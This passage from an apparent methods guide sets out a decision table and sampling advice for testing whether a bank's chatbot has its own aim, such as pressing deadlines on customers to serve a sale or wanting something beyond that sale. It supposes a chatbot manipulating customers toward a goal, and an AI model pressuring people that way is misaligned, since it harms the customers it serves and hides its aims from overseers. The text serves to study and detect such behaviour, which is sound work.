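| Same direction under both goals | Stop | Stop | Stop | The deadlines serve the sale, but something else, such as the model's own leaning, outweighs the goal's effect on ratings |
| Reverses with the goal | Continue | Stop | Stop | The deadlines serve the sale, but the chatbot does not weigh its size against the cost, or can't do the sum |
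| Reverses with the goal | Stop | Continue | Stop | The chatbot may want something beyond this sale, so the bank should test a second outcome |
| Reverses with the goal | Stop | Stop | Continue | No claim about aim until copies of the chatbot show that they understood the order was final |
| None detected | Continue | Continue | Continue | The study found neither influence nor aim, which does not show that the chatbot is harmless |
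| Any | Any test unclear | | | Report the intervals and give no overall verdict on aim |

The adjusting chatbot falls in the first row and the enthusiastic one in the second. A result of "none detected" also needs an interval. If the goal of fund A had raised ratings by 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, the bank could rule out an effect of more than about 4.5 points, but not a smaller one that would still matter across a million customers.

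If the result is unclear, researchers may be tempted to keep collecting replies until the interval clears the threshold. Repeated checking makes a verdict by chance more likely, so the plan should allow at most one extra batch, of a size fixed in advance. The batch should come from new conversations because, at a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of replies to the same 80 conversations would be worth only about 267 independent replies, compared with the 182 the bank already provides.
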